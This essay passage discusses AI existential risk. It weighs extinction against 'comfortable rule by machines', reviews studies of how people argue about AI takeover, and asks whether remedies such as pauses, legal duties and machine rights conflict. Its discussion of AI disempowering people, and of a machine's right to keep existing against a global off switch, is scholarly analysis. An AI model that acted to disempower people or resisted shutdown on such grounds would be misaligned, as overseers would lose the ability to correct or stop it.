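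Different reasons for opposing human extinction lead to different conclusions if the species ends without violence. If people stopped having children, as they do in *R.U.R.*, and the last of them died content, it would be hard to name anyone whose rights were violated. Jonas would still object, because he thought people had a duty to ensure that there would still be people who could have duties. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk also covers this ending, since it would destroy humanity's potential.

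Comfortable rule by machines is harder to judge. Brownsword would call it a catastrophe because people would lose their agency. He says the same loss makes George Orwell's *1984* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* dystopian, since human existence is not in danger in either book and Huxley's citizens are mostly happy. Jonas thought that a society that became steadily easier to manage as its people lost autonomy would have to ask whether the human enterprise was still worthwhile, and their consent would not have reassured him.

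Habermas held that no dependence among equals may be irreversible. He did not discuss a world in which people could never overrule the machines, but people in that world would depend on them for life. Hunt's duties are the hardest to apply. Machines that looked after everyone kindly might be the sort of grateful children Victor Frankenstein never had, but her list of duties does not settle when children should stop making decisions for their parents.

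Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. If the formal argument uses this definition, it also covers comfortable rule by machines, provided that governing themselves was part of people's potential. People who could never do so again would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if they remained healthy. Carlsmith's calculation also covers this outcome, since people could lose power permanently without dying out.

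Many people who worry about existential catastrophe share Jonas and Brownsword's worry about a contented population that no longer runs its own affairs. This overlap is easy to miss because the signatories of the 2023 statement named only extinction, and scholars who study the debate also tend to begin with violence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), for example, open their review with hostile takeover, societal collapse and apocalyptic destruction.

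Carlsmith's last premise, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, depends on the judgement that self-government matters, which no forecast can establish. Someone who measured humanity's potential by happiness could consider the same outcome a triumph. *Democratising Risk* includes the ethical implications of such catastrophes among the four things that existential risk studies aims to understand or prevent, so researchers in the field have reason to read Jonas and Habermas on what makes a human life worth continuing.

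Counting deaths also hides the overlap. A 5% chance of existential catastrophe means an expected loss of about 400 million lives only if everyone dies. If half of that chance were a chance of comfortable rule by machines, the expected loss would be 200 million lives. Posner's method, which puts a price on each life, would assign no loss to machine rule.

A different group of theorists worries about people who are free but don't exercise moral judgement. Brownsword would say that such people had kept their agency but lost their moral agency. He compares their situation to *A Clockwork Orange* and, with less alarm, to B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community whose children behave well without seeming to have any choice. Habermas thought a life without morality would not be worth living.

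For Jonas, much would depend on whether people had lost the ability to make moral judgements or only the habit, since people who could start judging again would still be candidates for a moral order. Hunt might ask whether they still cared for one another. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby has usually not weighed the reasons, and a world with little moral judgement could still contain a good deal of that sort of love.

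Most formal arguments would give no grounds for objecting to this world, because nobody has died, people hold power, and the economy may be growing. A defender could reply that moral judgement is part of humanity's potential, but if "potential" includes whatever anyone values, the definition no longer distinguishes catastrophes from disappointments. The better reply is that people who never question their assistants might not notice when the advice became bad, and could gradually come to be ruled by machines.

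### Studies of how people argue

Bareis and colleagues studied what scholars assume when they write about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles on AI that mentioned topics such as existential risk, human extinction or rogue AI. They found 233 and kept 81 after removing duplicates and articles that did not fit. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

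Many of the articles describe AI as a rival that must beat people at games or exams. Many also assume that a dangerous machine would be conscious or self-aware, but few explain how it would become so. Bareis and colleagues found calculated probabilities and dates throughout, but almost no discussion of the chips, money, ownership and politics that any future AI would depend on.

The finding about consciousness is useful because the argument from misalignment does not require consciousness, and authors who add it weaken their case unnecessarily. Bareis and colleagues also complain, fairly, that figures make guesses seem objective.

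Their conclusion goes further than this evidence allows. They call these futures speculative "wishful worries" that policymakers need not put first, but 81 badly argued articles would not show that a danger is small. They also considered only articles in the two databases, which leaves out books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. David Thorstad, whose article they single out for praise, argues that slowing hardware and diminishing returns to research make explosive growth in machine intelligence unlikely. That argument looks weaker now because AI has improved very quickly since 2024, though Thorstad was arguing against the claim that machines will exceed people by as much as people exceed mice.

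Two of the other articles are relevant to comfortable rule by machines. Leggett argues that companies have already built a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human could, and have given it the single goal of a return on capital. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose to skip the question of what counts as AI and protect people's negative rights, such as the rights to life, security, property and freedom from torture. That would work well against killer machines, but people who lived comfortably under machines could have all of these rights and still not make any decisions.

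Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, asked which premises divide AI optimists from pessimists. They first circulated the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers. Two language models split each guest's reasoning about AI into premises, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and had the models identify the premises on which each pair differed.

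| Debate | Pairs whose conclusions contradict | Split over causes | Over forecasts | Over present facts | Over values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82.0% | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 36.9% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Human relationships | 25.7% | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The remaining disagreements were over definitions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

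Two of the guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether machines will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thinks that contact with human beings is better than contact with chatbots. He does not deny the chatbot maker Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that her product makes people less lonely, but measurements of loneliness could not refute his view.

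Values seem to matter more in the debate about relationships, but Koçak and colleagues had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare there. Values were not significantly more common in the disagreements than in the guests' arguments overall.

The low figure for values in the debate about existential risk shows only that these guests rarely differ over whether the outcomes they discuss would be bad, as one would expect when the outcome is everyone's death. They might disagree more often if Fridman asked whether they would accept happy lives under machines that decided everything. Most of the guests work on technology or write about it, so the study provides little evidence about how philosophers or lawyers disagree.

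*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three manifestos published between 2022 and 2025 describe the future, society, science and people's power to change course. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Another is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers study the harm AI does now, especially to poor and marginalised people.

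| Text | The future it fears | The future it wants | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers and kills people | Humanity survives | Governments, acting together through a global off switch |
| Andreessen | Fear and regulation bring stagnation | Growth brings abundance | Entrepreneurs in free markets |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing injustice | Technology serves the communities it affects | Those communities, who may refuse to have it built |

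Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy. They think this narrows the choices governments consider, and they prefer to judge policies by observable results. But a doctor who says a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. She may be wrong about the disease, or about there being only one treatment, and those are the claims to check. Judging by results also works better for biased software than for extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe the result. And three texts can't represent three movements, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they call their study a snapshot.

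The manifestos, as described, contain little concern about people losing the practice of moral judgement. DAIR comes closest to raising it, because its researchers insist that people must be able to say no.

### Do the remedies get in each other's way?

The proposed remedies include a pause in building the largest systems, a ban on some uses, rights for machines, legal duties for companies and a change of attitude. According to the editors of *Nature*, these remedies at least compete for attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors as telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

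Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, though one result pointed that way. Participants read five headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, while a control group read none. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of AI's present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear among the 4,800 people in the third experiment. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right about ordinary readers' concern, though an experiment with five headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage.

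Warnings of extinction may not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, drawing on existing research and a test of messages on 1,063 people. They say the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several work for campaign or policy groups, which gives them a professional interest in which messages work and experience of messages that don't.

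In 1972 Jonas thought fear could take the place of virtue when a danger was close enough to affect us, but not when it was distant. He wrote that only awe of the sacred could forbid distant dangers outright, and that nobody could summon religion on demand. Hunt would rather give people hope. Neither explains how a government could change people's attitudes in these ways, so changing attitudes is the remedy least likely to obstruct the others and the hardest to carry out.

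A pause is compatible with almost everything else in the table, since it gives citizens time to debate and engineers time to test. But it would do little to address Brownsword's concerns, because making a car that can't speed doesn't require a larger model, and people could keep handing their moral decisions to the assistants they already have.

Legal duties can serve several aims at once. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Critics said it drew attention to speculative dangers, but engineers who must test a model and answer for the results may well find ordinary faults too. A duty to keep a human in charge of certain decisions would help against both misaligned machines and the loss of moral practice.

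Rights for machines are more likely to conflict with the other remedies. If an AI system had a right to continue existing, the global off switch that MIRI wants would violate that right. A right not to suffer abuse is easier to reconcile with safety, since people may confine a dangerous animal without being cruel to it. The conflict is smallest before anyone builds the machine, because a machine that does not exist has no claim to stay switched on. People who want rights for machines therefore have their own reason to support a pause, which would let them find out whether such systems can suffer before companies make millions of them.

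The worst conflict arises within the effort to prevent extinction. To ensure that nobody could build a dangerous system, a government might require chips that cannot run one. Brownsword's restricted moralists would accept this, and it is hard to regret that engineers would lose the chance to show restraint. But the government would also have to stop people from making other chips, and it might set machines to watch every laboratory and factory. If no later parliament could switch those machines off, the government would have prevented extinction by bringing in rule by machines. Jonas, Habermas and Bostrom all have reason to insist that people could repeal such a scheme, since each of them worries most about what nobody can undo. But a later government could then repeal it recklessly, so some risk of extinction would remain.
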